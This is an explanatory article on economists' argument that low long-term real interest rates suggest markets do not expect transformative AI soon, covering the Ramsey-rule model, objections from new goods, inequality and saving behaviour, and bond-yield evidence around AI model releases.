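# Zach Mazlish on interest rates as evidence against near-term transformative AI

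## The authors, their claim and the model behind it

J. Zachary (Zach) Mazlish is a macroeconomist who also works on the economics of artificial intelligence. In January 2023, he, Trevor Chow and Basil Halperin published an argument about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They argued that anyone who expected it soon would have little reason to save, because they would shortly be either very rich or dead. If most investors thought this way, few people would want to lend, and long-term interest rates would be far higher than they were.

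Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the case in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people debate how to do the most good. The abbreviations stand for artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research, awarded the post a prize in its AI Worldviews Contest. An academic draft, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, followed in November 2023. In it, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish checked the argument against several families of macroeconomic model and added new evidence on growth and interest rates.

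The draft lists Chow at Stanford, Halperin at MIT and Mazlish at Oxford and its Global Priorities Institute, a research centre. Mazlish gave the same affiliation in March 2025 on *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, a study he wrote with Halperin on errors in economic forecasts. Halperin is now an assistant professor of economics at the University of Virginia.

By December 2024 the paper had a new title, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Mazlish discussed it that month on Macro Musings (2024), the podcast that David Beckworth hosts for the Mercatus Center. They talked about the "double-edged sword" of transformative AI, its effect on asset prices and the best monetary policy for a very fast-growing economy. A further version of the paper dates from June 2026. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) credit the paper with two results in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative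 AI?*, which they revised in July 2026. The first is that growth expectations and extinction risk push interest rates in the same direction. The second is that countries with higher growth, expected or realised, have higher medium-term real rates.

### Real interest rates and the choice the authors pose

A real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If a bond pays 5% a year and investors expect prices to rise by 3%, they expect the purchasing power of their money to grow by only about 2% a year. Economists care about the real rate because it measures how much future consumption people demand in return for giving up consumption now.

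Expected inflation can't be observed directly. Most research estimates it from past inflation, which Chow and colleagues show can be inaccurate. In September 2023, US inflation over the previous year was 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the year ahead. Using the first figure would have understated the real rate by one percentage point. Inflation-linked bonds largely avoid this problem because their payments rise with actual inflation, so their yields are already close to real interest rates. The US has issued such bonds, known as TIPS, only since 1997. Their yields still include some compensation for risk and for being harder to trade than ordinary bonds, but Chow and colleagues judge these distortions small.

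At the end of 2022 the yield on 30-year US inflation-linked bonds was 1.6%. It had averaged 0.7% over the year and had been below zero as late as March. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in autumn 2021 at a yield of minus 2.4%, so buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power over half a century. Austria's 100-year bond yielded less than 3% before adjusting for inflation.

The authors need the efficient market hypothesis (EMH) to get from these yields to a forecast. The EMH is the claim that prices already reflect public information, so nobody should expect to beat the market systematically. It still allows prices to be wrong. As Chow and colleagues put it, today's price is almost certainly wrong, but nobody knows whether it should be higher or lower. Whether the EMH holds for something as strange as transformative AI is a separate dispute.

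The authors therefore conclude that either the market is right and transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or the market is badly wrong. If the market is right, people with shorter timelines should lengthen them. If it is wrong, real rates are too low, and anyone who knows this can profit by betting that they will rise, or can borrow cheaply and spend the money now, for instance on AI safety research. The authors estimate that about $1 trillion is at stake in US government bonds alone. They lean towards the first possibility. They call their argument the best existing "outside view" evidence on timelines, meaning evidence from general regularities rather than from a detailed account of how AI will develop, but add that it is one model among several that a forecaster should weigh.

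### The Ramsey rule

The theory behind the claim fits in one line, which economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is time discounting (how much less people value the future than the present, partly because they might not be alive then), and σ is the smoothing preference (how strongly people want their consumption to stay even over time).

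The rule comes from a household deciding whether to save one more dollar. If it saves, it gives up a dollar's worth of consumption now and gets back a dollar plus interest next year. The interest has to make up for two things. The household cares somewhat less about next year than about this one, and ρ measures how much less. It may also be richer by then, and an extra dollar means less to a richer household. If consumption grows by g per cent, the value of an extra dollar falls by about σ times g per cent. When the interest rate is too low to make up for both, people want to borrow more than others want to lend, and the rate rises until the two amounts match.

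In the authors' baseline, σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, so an economy that grows by 2% a year has a real rate of 1% + 2% = 3%. They use "aligned AI" to mean AI that serves human aims and speeds up growth. For its growth rate, they take a figure from the researcher Tom Davidson, who defines "explosive growth" as at least 30% a year. With 30% growth, the rule gives a real rate of 31%. Real rates in the authors' data, which for Britain go back to 1985, never exceeded 5%.

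The exact rate depends heavily on σ. The November 2023 draft puts the usual estimates between 0.5 and 5 in the post's notation (the draft itself uses σ for the inverse). Even at 0.5, 30% growth would mean a real rate of 16%, so the effect is large throughout the standard range. In some models growth does not raise rates at all, but those models change the rule itself, not just the value of σ.

The risk of unaligned AI, which the authors define as AI that causes human extinction, raises ρ. In the post's example, you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that otherwise your income will stay the same. If you can borrow $10 at zero interest, you expect to repay only $5, because half the time nobody will be there to collect. Borrowing remains a bargain until the interest rate reaches 100%, when you would owe $20 on the $10 loan. Lenders need that same rate to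 expect their $10 back. By the same reasoning, an extinction risk of 3% a year adds roughly three percentage points to ρ and so to the interest rate.

It matters that the catastrophe is total, because extinction would make savings useless to everyone, including heirs. A disaster that left people alive but poor would instead be a reason to save more, and most economists think such risks lower real rates.

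The argument is unusual in that people who expect advanced AI equally soon should agree about its effect on interest rates, even if they disagree strongly about whether it will be wonderful or fatal. The speed of the transition doesn't matter much either. The interest rate on a 30-year bond depends on how much people expect to be consuming when it pays out, whether growth picks up gradually before transformative AI arrives or jumps afterwards.

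### The model with uncertain timelines

Nobody is certain of 30% growth or of extinction, so the 31% figure is only an illustration. For a realistic comparison, Chow and colleagues built a small model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. They took the chances from a 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who had estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain and when that much would be available. Smoothed out, her forecast gives a yearly chance of 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052.

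In the model, the economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance that the AI is unaligned and everyone dies. Otherwise, growth jumps to 30% a year. The 15% figure was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. Time discounting is again 1% and the smoothing preference 1.

The model gives a real rate of 2.8% for any length of loan if there is no prospect of transformative AI, and a 30-year rate of 5.9% under Cotra's timelines. The actual rate was 1.6%.

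Why three points and not thirty? A hand calculation, which is not in the post, shows where they come from. Take the grimmest case, in which every arrival of transformative AI means extinction. The chance that it has still not arrived after 30 years is

0.98^8 × 0.97^6 × 0.96^16 ≈ 0.37

Without any AI risk, a lender would want (1.01 × 1.018)^30, or about $2.30, back in 30 years for each dollar lent today. If there is only a 37% chance that anyone will be alive to spend the money, the lender wants $2.30 divided by 0.37, a little over $6.20. The yearly rate therefore solves

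(1 + r)^30 = (1.01 × 1.018)^30 / 0.37

which gives r ≈ 6.3%. This is also the authors' result when they set the chance of misalignment to 100%.

If instead every arrival is aligned, the lender is repaid but has little need for the money. Ten years after growth jumps to 30%, people consume more than eleven times what they would have consumed without AI, and with σ at 1 an extra dollar is worth about 9% as much to them. After 20 years it is worth less than 1%. Repayment therefore matters much only if AI arrives shortly before the bond falls due, or not at all. The authors put the interest rate in this case at 5.8%, which implies that the 0.37 in the formula becomes about 0.42. This rate differs by half a percentage point from the rate when every arrival kills everyone.

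Great wealth would make a bond's payout nearly as worthless to its holder as extinction would. Andrews and Farboodi make the more general point that an extra payment would be worth nothing to investors after an extinction, and could also be worth nothing in an economy so abundant that everyone already had all they wanted. The forecast therefore does not depend on settling how likely AI is to be aligned. It also depends little on the 30% growth figure, which looks like the boldest assumption in the model, because faster growth could raise the rate only towards the 6.3% of the extinction case.

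The rise in the interest rate depends mainly on the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives, and is roughly equal to it. Cotra's probabilities average about 3.3% a year over the 30 years, and they add about three percentage points to the interest rate. The same rule of thumb roughly accounts for the results on shorter timelines. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years means about 13% a year, and a 50% chance within ten years means just under 7% a year.

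| Chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's timelines) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

In the table, the model predicts a real rate of 2.8% without AI, 1.2 points above the actual 1.6%. The authors say this is a known fault of such simple models, which leave out, for example, the saving people do as a precaution, and they ask readers to look at the rise and not the level. That seems fair, but the error is larger than the whole effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, so we can't tell from the 1.6% yield whether the market puts the chance at 20% or ignores AI entirely. Very short timelines would add 6.5 or 13 points, taking the real rate well past anything in the authors' data, a rise too large for any plausible fault in the model to hide.

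The authors' own reading is a little bolder. They concede that nobody can extract an exact forecast from the rate, and they say the market is "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within about ten years. They also conclude that investors do not expect any timeline as short as Cotra's, for which the predicted rise is three points. When they tested that case by adding a 20% chance that growth stops for good by 2053, which gives people a reason to save, Cotra's timelines still raised the 30-year rate by 2.1 points.

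### Why bonds and not shares

In an appendix to the post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that it is futile to look for signs of AI in the shares of chipmakers and technology companies, which is where most people who search financial markets for such signs look. Their main reason is that Alphabet or the chipmaker TSMC may earn huge profits if AI is aligned, but their shares will be worth nothing, along with everything else, if it is unaligned. If investors expected transformative AI next year and were evenly split on whether it would be fatal, share prices might barely change. Interest rates do not have this problem because aligned and unaligned AI move them "in the same direction", as Halperin said on a Future of Life Institute podcast in 2025.

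Even aligned AI might not make shareholders rich. When the authors wrote, OpenAI capped the profits its investors could take, and they thought it very plausible that a government would try to nationalise a company with transformative technology. The first company to develop such technology may also have no publicly traded shares, in which case stock indexes would not directly reflect its success.

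A share is worth its future dividends, discounted at a rate that moves with the real interest rate. The last difficulty is that transformative AI would raise both the dividends and the discount rate. In the simplest textbook formula, a share's price is its dividend divided by r − g, where g is now also the growth rate of dividends. Substituting the Ramsey rule for r makes the divisor ρ + (σ − 1)g. When σ is 1, growth has no effect on the price. When σ is 2 and ρ is 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 5% doubles the divisor from 3% to 6% and halves the price. When σ is below 1, growth raises the price. (The appendix reverses this condition, apparently by mistake.) Economists disagree about whether σ is above or below 1, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

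A commenter on the appendix accepted nearly all of this but still thought the authors had gone too far. Most big chipmakers are public companies, new rivals find it hard to displace them, and they gain whenever demand for computing is about to rise. One can also compare their shares with the rest of the stock market. This largely resolves the last difficulty, since a higher discount rate pulls down all shares, but it does not help with the first. Chip shares can also outrun the market because investors expect a very profitable product while economic growth stays at 2%, and such a rise would be weak evidence for transformative AI.

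## Objections that transformative AI need not raise interest rates

Officials at the US Federal Reserve disagree about how an AI boom would affect interest rates, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expects companies to want more capital and households, anticipating higher earnings, to save less. He has already raised his estimate of the long-run real rate. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, and the economist Stephen Miran expect AI to expand what the economy can produce, so the Fed could hold real rates lower for some time without causing inflation.

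A central bank can hold rates down for a few years, while many prices and wages are slow to adjust. Chow and colleagues consider longer periods, over which expected growth helps determine the real rate. An economy whose capacity expands faster grows faster, so by the Ramsey rule its long-run rate should be higher. The rate will be lower or unchanged only if faster growth does not make people less willing to save.

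### Uncertain growth

The basic rule treats growth as known. The 2023 draft also has a version for uncertain growth, which in the post's notation is

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²Var

Here g is average growth and Var is its variance, which measures how far growth could stray from the average. The new term lowers the rate because bad outcomes count for more than good ones. Suppose your consumption is equally likely to double or halve next year, so that on average it rises by 25%. With σ at 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to you if your consumption doubles and twice as much if it halves. On average it is worth 25% more next year than today, so you would save even though you expect to be richer.

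Uncertainty about growth must be large to cancel the effect of faster growth on interest rates. With σ = 1, a three-point rise in expected growth raises the rate by three points. The variance term offsets this rise when Var/2 = 0.03, which requires a standard deviation of √0.06, or about 24 percentage points. With a standard deviation of two points, the term lowers the rate by only 0.02 points.

That threshold assumes that each year's growth is independent of the last. But someone who expects transformative AI is unsure whether growth will be fast or slow over the next 30 years as a whole. Because this uncertainty compounds from year to year, it makes the variance term for a 30-year bond 30 times as large. A standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points in the 30-year average growth rate would then be enough.

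Even so, the objection works only if there is a real chance that AI leaves people alive but poorer. If average growth follows a bell curve centred on 5% with that standard deviation, consumption has a 13% chance of being lower in 30 years than it is now. Chow and colleagues point out that the rate always rises when a prospect raises consumption in some outcomes and lowers it in none, as when growth could be either 2% or 30%. The objection does not apply to the extinction case, where the risk enters through ρ. Andrews and Farboodi, who study bond yields around AI releases, also find that changes in uncertainty about growth do not appear to drive their results.

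### New goods and relative consumption

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, questions whether richer people get so much less from an extra dollar. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, he imagines a society called the Golden Horde, where the only consumption good is the horse. Someone there who already owned plenty of horses would have little use for more money, but a rich person today can spend it on things that didn't exist then. Growth gives people new reasons to want money because it brings new products as well as more of the old ones.

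Trammell argued in a 2023 paper that people may tire quickly of the goods on sale today and still save a great deal, because an extra dollar will be worth more once new products exist. The paper's abstract appears in *Growth models and new goods* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

On this argument, growth need not make an extra dollar less valuable. In a simple version, which is not Trammell's own, new products raise the value of an extra dollar by h per cent a year at any given level of spending, and the rule becomes r = ρ + σg − h. If h equals σg, growth has no effect on the rate, and if h is larger, growth lowers it.

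Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, argues that transformative AI could lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's January 2025 post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* consists of a passage by him. He notes that televisions have become cheaper and much better. If AI greatly improved goods without changing their prices, a dollar would buy more satisfaction later than now, so people would save more, and falling interest rates could signal that AGI is coming.

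Decker also made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*. A commenter who had raised the same point about the 2023 post took a middle position. The commenter thought that new goods had slowed the fall in the value of an extra dollar in the past but had not stopped it, and that most investors who expected an AI boom would probably expect the same for themselves. If so, interest rates do not directly reveal investors' beliefs about AI, but low rates are still evidence that most investors do not expect AGI soon. One reply was that AI might lengthen lives, which would give people much more to save for. The commenter agreed that this could matter, depending on what the extra years cost.

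In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines*, Halperin called new goods one of the two or three best arguments against the whole thesis. He was not persuaded, partly because growth and real rates have risen together in the past, when new goods were also appearing. He also thought that after years of 30% growth people would be rich enough to afford life extension without having saved for it. But he conceded that AI might bring more new kinds of goods than earlier growth did, and he knew of no definitive study of how much past growth came from new products rather than more of the old ones.

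His second reply takes the 30% for granted. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technological progress could in principle speed up by many orders of magnitude while real GDP growth hardly changed. If so, AI could transform people's lives without producing the growth that the model relies on.

A related objection is that people may care about how much they consume compared with everyone else. In the extreme case where they care only about this comparison, an AI boom that raised everyone's consumption equally would leave an extra dollar worth as much to them as before, so they would have no reason to save less. If they also care somewhat about their own consumption in absolute terms, growth still raises interest rates, though by less. The effect also remains if people compare their consumption with their own past consumption.

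Chow and colleagues accept in the draft that new goods or purely relative preferences could remove the effect of aligned AI on real rates, but add that extinction risk would still raise them. It would, but by much less than the original prediction. In the baseline model there is a 63% chance that transformative AI arrives within 30 years and a 15% chance that it is then fatal, so the chance of extinction is about 9.5%. If growth had no effect, that risk would add about 0.3 percentage points to the 30-year rate, compared with three in the full model. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would add about half a point instead of 13. The prediction would also depend on how dangerous AI is. If the chance that it is fatal were 50% instead of 15%, Cotra's timelines would add 1.3 points.

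### Unequal gains

A worker can easily imagine surviving transformative AI but ending up poorer, because AI could take over the job while someone else collects the profits. If only a small elite expects to be rich next year, everyone else may go on saving. Chow and colleagues accept that this would dampen the rise in rates, but they think people overrate the effect. Asset prices roughly reflect a wealth-weighted average across investors, so the saving of the rich matters most. Chow and colleagues also argue that a whole economy could not grow by 30% a year without benefits throughout it.

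Halperin has since ranked inequality among the strongest objections too. He says people in San Francisco tend to say either that they have stopped saving for their children's education or that they are saving hard because the future is so uncertain. He sketches a case in which most people lose their jobs by 2030 and the richest 1% own everything. Fear of unemployment would hold rates down for the first five years, and the growing consumption of the 1% would push them up for the next five. A ten-year rate averages the two periods, so half of its term would still reflect the consumption boom.

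Fear of losing a job can make workers want to save even when they expect their income to rise on average. A worker who sees a 90% chance of earning 30% more next year and a 10% chance of losing 80% of their income expects an average rise of 19%. With σ at 1, however, an extra dollar next year is worth 0.9/1.3 + 0.1/0.2, or about 1.19 times as much to them as one today. If they have no savings, they will want to save at any interest rate above minus 15%.

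The draft models such risks by assuming that people cannot insure their incomes. In the simplest of these models, the interest rate depends on the person who most wants to save, and the Ramsey rule gains a negative term for the risk that person faces. If that risk stays the same, growth raises the rate by as much as before. But AI that threatened jobs would increase both growth and risk, so the rate could rise or fall. The result also fits poorly with the idea of a wealth-weighted average, since the person who most wants to save need not be rich.

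Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models of how people would save if they expected AI to take over their work, and the models reach opposite conclusions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca 2025) assumes that all households are alike. When transformative AI arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI replaces all human labour. The wages go to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share of that control depends on how much capital it owns at that moment. In the main case, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more of the AI labour. The total is fixed, so one household can gain only at the expense of others.

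Someone who lends a dollar instead of buying capital gives up a share of all future wages, so the interest rate has to compensate for that loss. The resulting premium over the ordinary return on capital grows with the chance that AI arrives soon and with the value of the wages at stake. Because the households are identical, they all save more and none increases its share.

Maresca ran the model with timelines based on Cotra's forecasts and with shorter ones from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Without the race for capital, the model matches the growth case in Chow and colleagues' paper.

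| Timelines | Race for capital | 1-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | Yes | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | No | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | Yes | 16.34% | 12.47% |

The race affects one-year rates most, and without it they hardly respond to AI. It also leads households to save about 80% of output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme. Without the race, households run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years.

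The result depends heavily on the assumption that bonds do not count towards a household's share of AI labour. In reality, an investor who expects transformative AI can sell a government bond and buy shares. If bonds counted as much as capital, they would carry the same advantage and would not need to pay a premium. Households' extra saving would still drive down the return on capital, and interest rates would fall with it.

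Maresca's second paper, from 2026, drops the assumption that households are alike. Its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. In the baseline case, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets, rises from 6% to over 20%. AI lowers bond yields slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt it very quickly.

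The two models differ mainly in who can own capital. In the 2025 model, every household can buy it, so lenders demand a high rate to lend their money instead. In the 2026 model, as Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* explains, people who live on their wages have no access to risky assets. Because they expect AI to erode their purchasing power, they save as much as they can, which pushes the safe rate down. Maresca did not present either model as a forecast. He said the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

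The equity premium suggests that owners of capital would not borrow and invest enough to push low interest rates back up, because borrowing to invest makes their own fortunes riskier. *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline*, which studies the past fall in real rates rather than AI, describes a similar effect. As share ownership becomes concentrated in fewer hands, shareholders carry more leverage and their consumption becomes more volatile. By the variance term, that volatility gives even the rich a reason to want safe assets. Weighting investors by wealth therefore does not guarantee that rates will rise.

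The economist Scott Sumner (2026), in *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy*, does not find the income distribution in models with falling rates plausible. Sumner gives no reasons, but Halperin argues that it is hard for an economy to grow by 30% a year and leave a large part of the population worse off. He cites China, where inequality soared during the boom while poverty fell sharply. He also grants that much depends on politics, and that the US did little for workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports.

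Sumner's doubt is more plausible at 30% growth than at 11%. If AI took over all paid work, and wages had made up 64% of output, as they do in Maresca's 2025 model, ten years of 30% growth would make output almost 14 times as large. A transfer of less than 5% of that output would then replace all lost wages. After ten years of 11% growth, the transfer would have to be about 23% of output. Workers would go on saving unless they believed in advance that a government would make the transfer.

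None of this matters for the extinction case, since everyone would lose everything.

### Planning for survival

A commenter on the 2023 post disputed the extinction case. Card players in a losing position assume that they will draw the one card that can save them, because their choices make no difference otherwise. The commenter argued that people who fear extinction should likewise plan for the outcomes in which they survive, and that they would then regret having borrowed. If this is right, extinction risk does not raise ρ.

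In the commenter's example, there is a 50% chance that the world will end tomorrow, and someone offers you $1 million today for a holiday home worth $1.5 million, which you would hand over the day after tomorrow. If you could benefit from the money before the end, you would gain $1 million and expect to give up only $750,000, for an expected gain of $250,000. If you couldn't benefit in time, the money would be useless to you if the world ended, and you would be $500,000 poorer if it didn't, for an expected loss of $250,000.

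You probably couldn't benefit from extra money with one day left before a catastrophe, but you could with several years left. The comparison with cards fails in that case because a card player cares only about who wins, whereas money spent before a catastrophe has still bought something.

Another commenter was also sceptical after working through a longer example. A woman has $5 million to spend over 50 years, or $100,000 a year, and learns that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five years. If she can borrow at zero interest and her σ is 1, her best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that. The commenter calculated that this would raise her expected wellbeing only from 82.5 to 82.9, and concluded that she would probably not bother if she had to pay interest.

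The gain is larger than it looks, because on the commenter's own scale it is worth as much as spending 3% more in every year she is alive. Her plan also shows that she strongly wants to shift her spending at zero interest. She would be content with an even $100,000 a year only if a dollar lent today returned two dollars after five years, an interest rate of about 15% a year. If most savers were in her position, rates would have to rise a lot before lending and borrowing balanced.

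A third commenter suggested that she would spend the money on preventing the catastrophe. Others doubted that she could achieve much, but spending on prevention would still leave her with less to lend. The objection is more convincing as a claim about psychology, because real people may not rearrange their finances for a gain of 3%, especially if they find it hard to take the danger seriously.

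## What bond yields show about growth, mortality and AI news

Data can partly test whether people save less when they expect to be richer. The simplest evidence in the November 2023 draft comes from inflation-linked bonds in four countries: Britain since 1985, Canada since 1991, Australia since 1995 and the US since 1999. Chow and colleagues compared each country's real yield on the last trading day of every year with economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. Growth tended to be faster after years when yields were high. In their fitted line for ten years, each extra percentage point of yield goes with about one extra percentage point of annual growth. The US yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 gives a forecast of 2.6% growth a year, and the British yield of minus 0.2% gives a forecast of 0.7%.

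The data contain far fewer independent observations than years. The decades starting in 2000 and 2001, for example, share nine years, so the US record holds little more than two separate decades. Growth in the four countries also tends to rise and fall together. Other things changed over the period too, such as the ageing of populations, which slows growth and makes people save more for longer retirements. Ageing could have lowered both growth and yields even if neither affected the other.

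### Forecasts from 89 countries

The second test uses forecasts instead of later outcomes. Consensus Economics, a company that surveys professional forecasters, collects ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. Chow and colleagues compared the growth forecasts with two measures of the ten-year real rate. One was the yield on inflation-linked bonds, for countries that had them. The other was the yield on ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation, which covers many more countries but is less precise.

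They also subtracted an estimate of default risk, based on the price of insurance against a government's failure to pay, because yields can rise just because lenders doubt they will be repaid. Chow and colleagues suspect this is why one well-known history of interest rates shows real rates jumping during the Napoleonic wars.

They trust changes over time most because these adjustments are rough. The table shows how many percentage points the real rate rose with each one-point rise in expected growth.

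| Change measured over | Linked bonds, consumption growth | Linked bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive surveys | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

All twelve estimates are positive, eleven are statistically significant at the 5% level, and the average is 0.53. If the Ramsey rule held exactly and nothing else interfered, the average would equal σ, so the data suggest a smoothing preference about half as strong as in the authors' baseline. The fit is loose, with changes in expected growth explaining at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates (the R² of the regression), and usually 5% or less.

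Chow and colleagues wrote in the draft's abstract that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates, but these regressions can't establish causation. They planned a better test using announcements of new patents, which might raise growth expectations for reasons unrelated to interest rates, but that part was still marked "In progress". Andrews and Farboodi, describing the June 2026 version, mention positive correlations but no causal test. They contrast its results with several earlier studies that found only a modest link between growth and real rates, or a negative one. Those studies used shorter-term rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both. Short-term rates can hide a positive link over longer periods, because the economy slows for a while when a central bank raises them.

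If transformative AI raised growth from 2% to 30%, an increase of 28 points, a coefficient of 0.5 would mean a 14-point rise in the real rate. The rise would be 5.6 points with a coefficient of 0.2, roughly the lowest estimate in the table, and 28 points with a coefficient of 1. Even a rise of 5.6 points would take long-term US real rates above anything in the paper's data.

But nobody has observed expected growth change by nearly that much. Chow and colleagues left out cases where GDP growth forecasts moved by more than half a point between surveys, so a 28-point jump is over fifty times as large as any move in their main sample. The true effect could be larger than 0.5, because errors in measuring expectations tend to push such estimates towards zero. It could also be smaller if an AI boom, unlike earlier booms, made workers fear for their jobs.

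The estimates are more reliable for an ordinary boom, but less useful. If AI raised expected growth from 2% to 3%, the real rate would rise by about half a percentage point, and many other things can move it by that much.

### Mortality and saving

The evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner is thinner, and most of it concerns individuals. Chow and colleagues cite two studies from Malawi. Baranov and Kohler (2018) used the fact that a new AIDS treatment reached some places earlier than others, and found that longer life expectancy led people to save more and spend more on education. Ciancio and colleagues (2020) gave more accurate information to people who were too pessimistic about their life expectancy, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock.

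Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found in US survey data that people who were pessimistic about their survival saved less, even after accounting for risk attitudes, cognitive ability and socioeconomic circumstances.

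These findings fit the idea that people provide less for the future when they expect less of it, but they are weak evidence about interest rates. If a few thousand people save less, lenders elsewhere can easily make up the difference. College also differs from other saving because a degree pays off over a working life, so a shorter life makes it a worse investment even for someone who cares just as much about the future. On the other hand, a person who expects to die early may keep saving for their children, so the studies could understate how people would react to a threat to everyone.

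The Cold War threat of nuclear war was more widely shared. In their draft, Chow and colleagues write that Americans who thought nuclear war more likely saved more, which would contradict their theory, yet they present the result as support for it. The title of the survey study they cite, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1993), suggests the opposite result. They also cite a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, in which national saving was lower where people feared nuclear war more. None of this is strong evidence, because the survey covered only 431 people and many who feared a nuclear war may have expected to live through it, which is a reason to save.

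### Bond yields around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied how investors react to AI news. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and tracked US bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. They should have risen if the new models made explosive growth or extinction seem closer.

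To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years and repeated the calculation for each set. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the fall around the real dates was significant over 15 trading days on either side, but not over the full 30 days.

The result became clearer when they used Metaculus forecasts of when the first general AI system will arrive to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases, and yields fell significantly over both windows. The forecast moved later around the other 13, and yields did not change significantly.

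This makes a coincidence less likely, but 30 events is a small sample, and the result is no longer significant without certain pairs or trios of dates. One of the dates, the release of GPT-4 and the first Claude model in March 2023, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which gave investors a separate reason to buy safe bonds. Neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia reacted in any lasting way, which is odd if these releases were important news.

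Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but leave open what those investors expect. In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points, or did some of both. Multiplied by 30 releases, the figures become 1.47 and 2.93 points.

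Those totals are hard to believe. A yearly probability can't fall by 2.93 percentage points unless it started at least that high, and Cotra's timelines average only about 3.3% a year. Investors would have had to start with timelines almost as short as hers and then abandon nearly all of that belief during three years of rapid progress. Extreme outcomes also can't be the whole explanation, because the relative price of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds changed at long maturities. Extinction would make both kinds of bond equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative price.

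Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the model's assumptions implausible and turn to other explanations. One is Maresca's 2026 model, in which AI lowers safe rates while growth rises. Another is that the gains from AI go mostly to wealthy people, who save a large share of what they receive.

### Treasuries as a bet on growth

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an April 2026 paper by the economist Hanno Lustig with Kung and Paron, argues that good news about growth should lower the yields on ordinary US government bonds. The government services its debt out of future budget surpluses, and faster growth raises tax revenue far more than it raises spending, so anyone who holds US government debt is betting on productivity. By the rules of thumb of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue would fall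 by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion.

Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 points of yearly growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt, which is now about $32 trillion. If investors took this fully into account, yields would fall by about 0.7 points (1.01 according to a note at the end of their post). The actual fall around AI releases was much smaller, so by this reasoning investors have become only slightly more hopeful about growth.

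This does not contradict the Ramsey rule. Lustig, Kung and Paron assume that real rates rise one for one with productivity growth in the long run. Yields fall anyway because investors expect less inflation, ask for less compensation for lending over long periods, and accept a lower return for the safety and convenience of government debt. These changes could hide a small rise in the real rate but hardly one of 6 or 13 percentage points, because the compensation for inflation and risk in a yield is limited. The effect also depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue. The tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

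Some of the evidence fits this explanation poorly. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around the releases that brought good news, even though companies do not collect taxes. AI could make some companies safer borrowers too, so the fall in corporate yields is not decisive.

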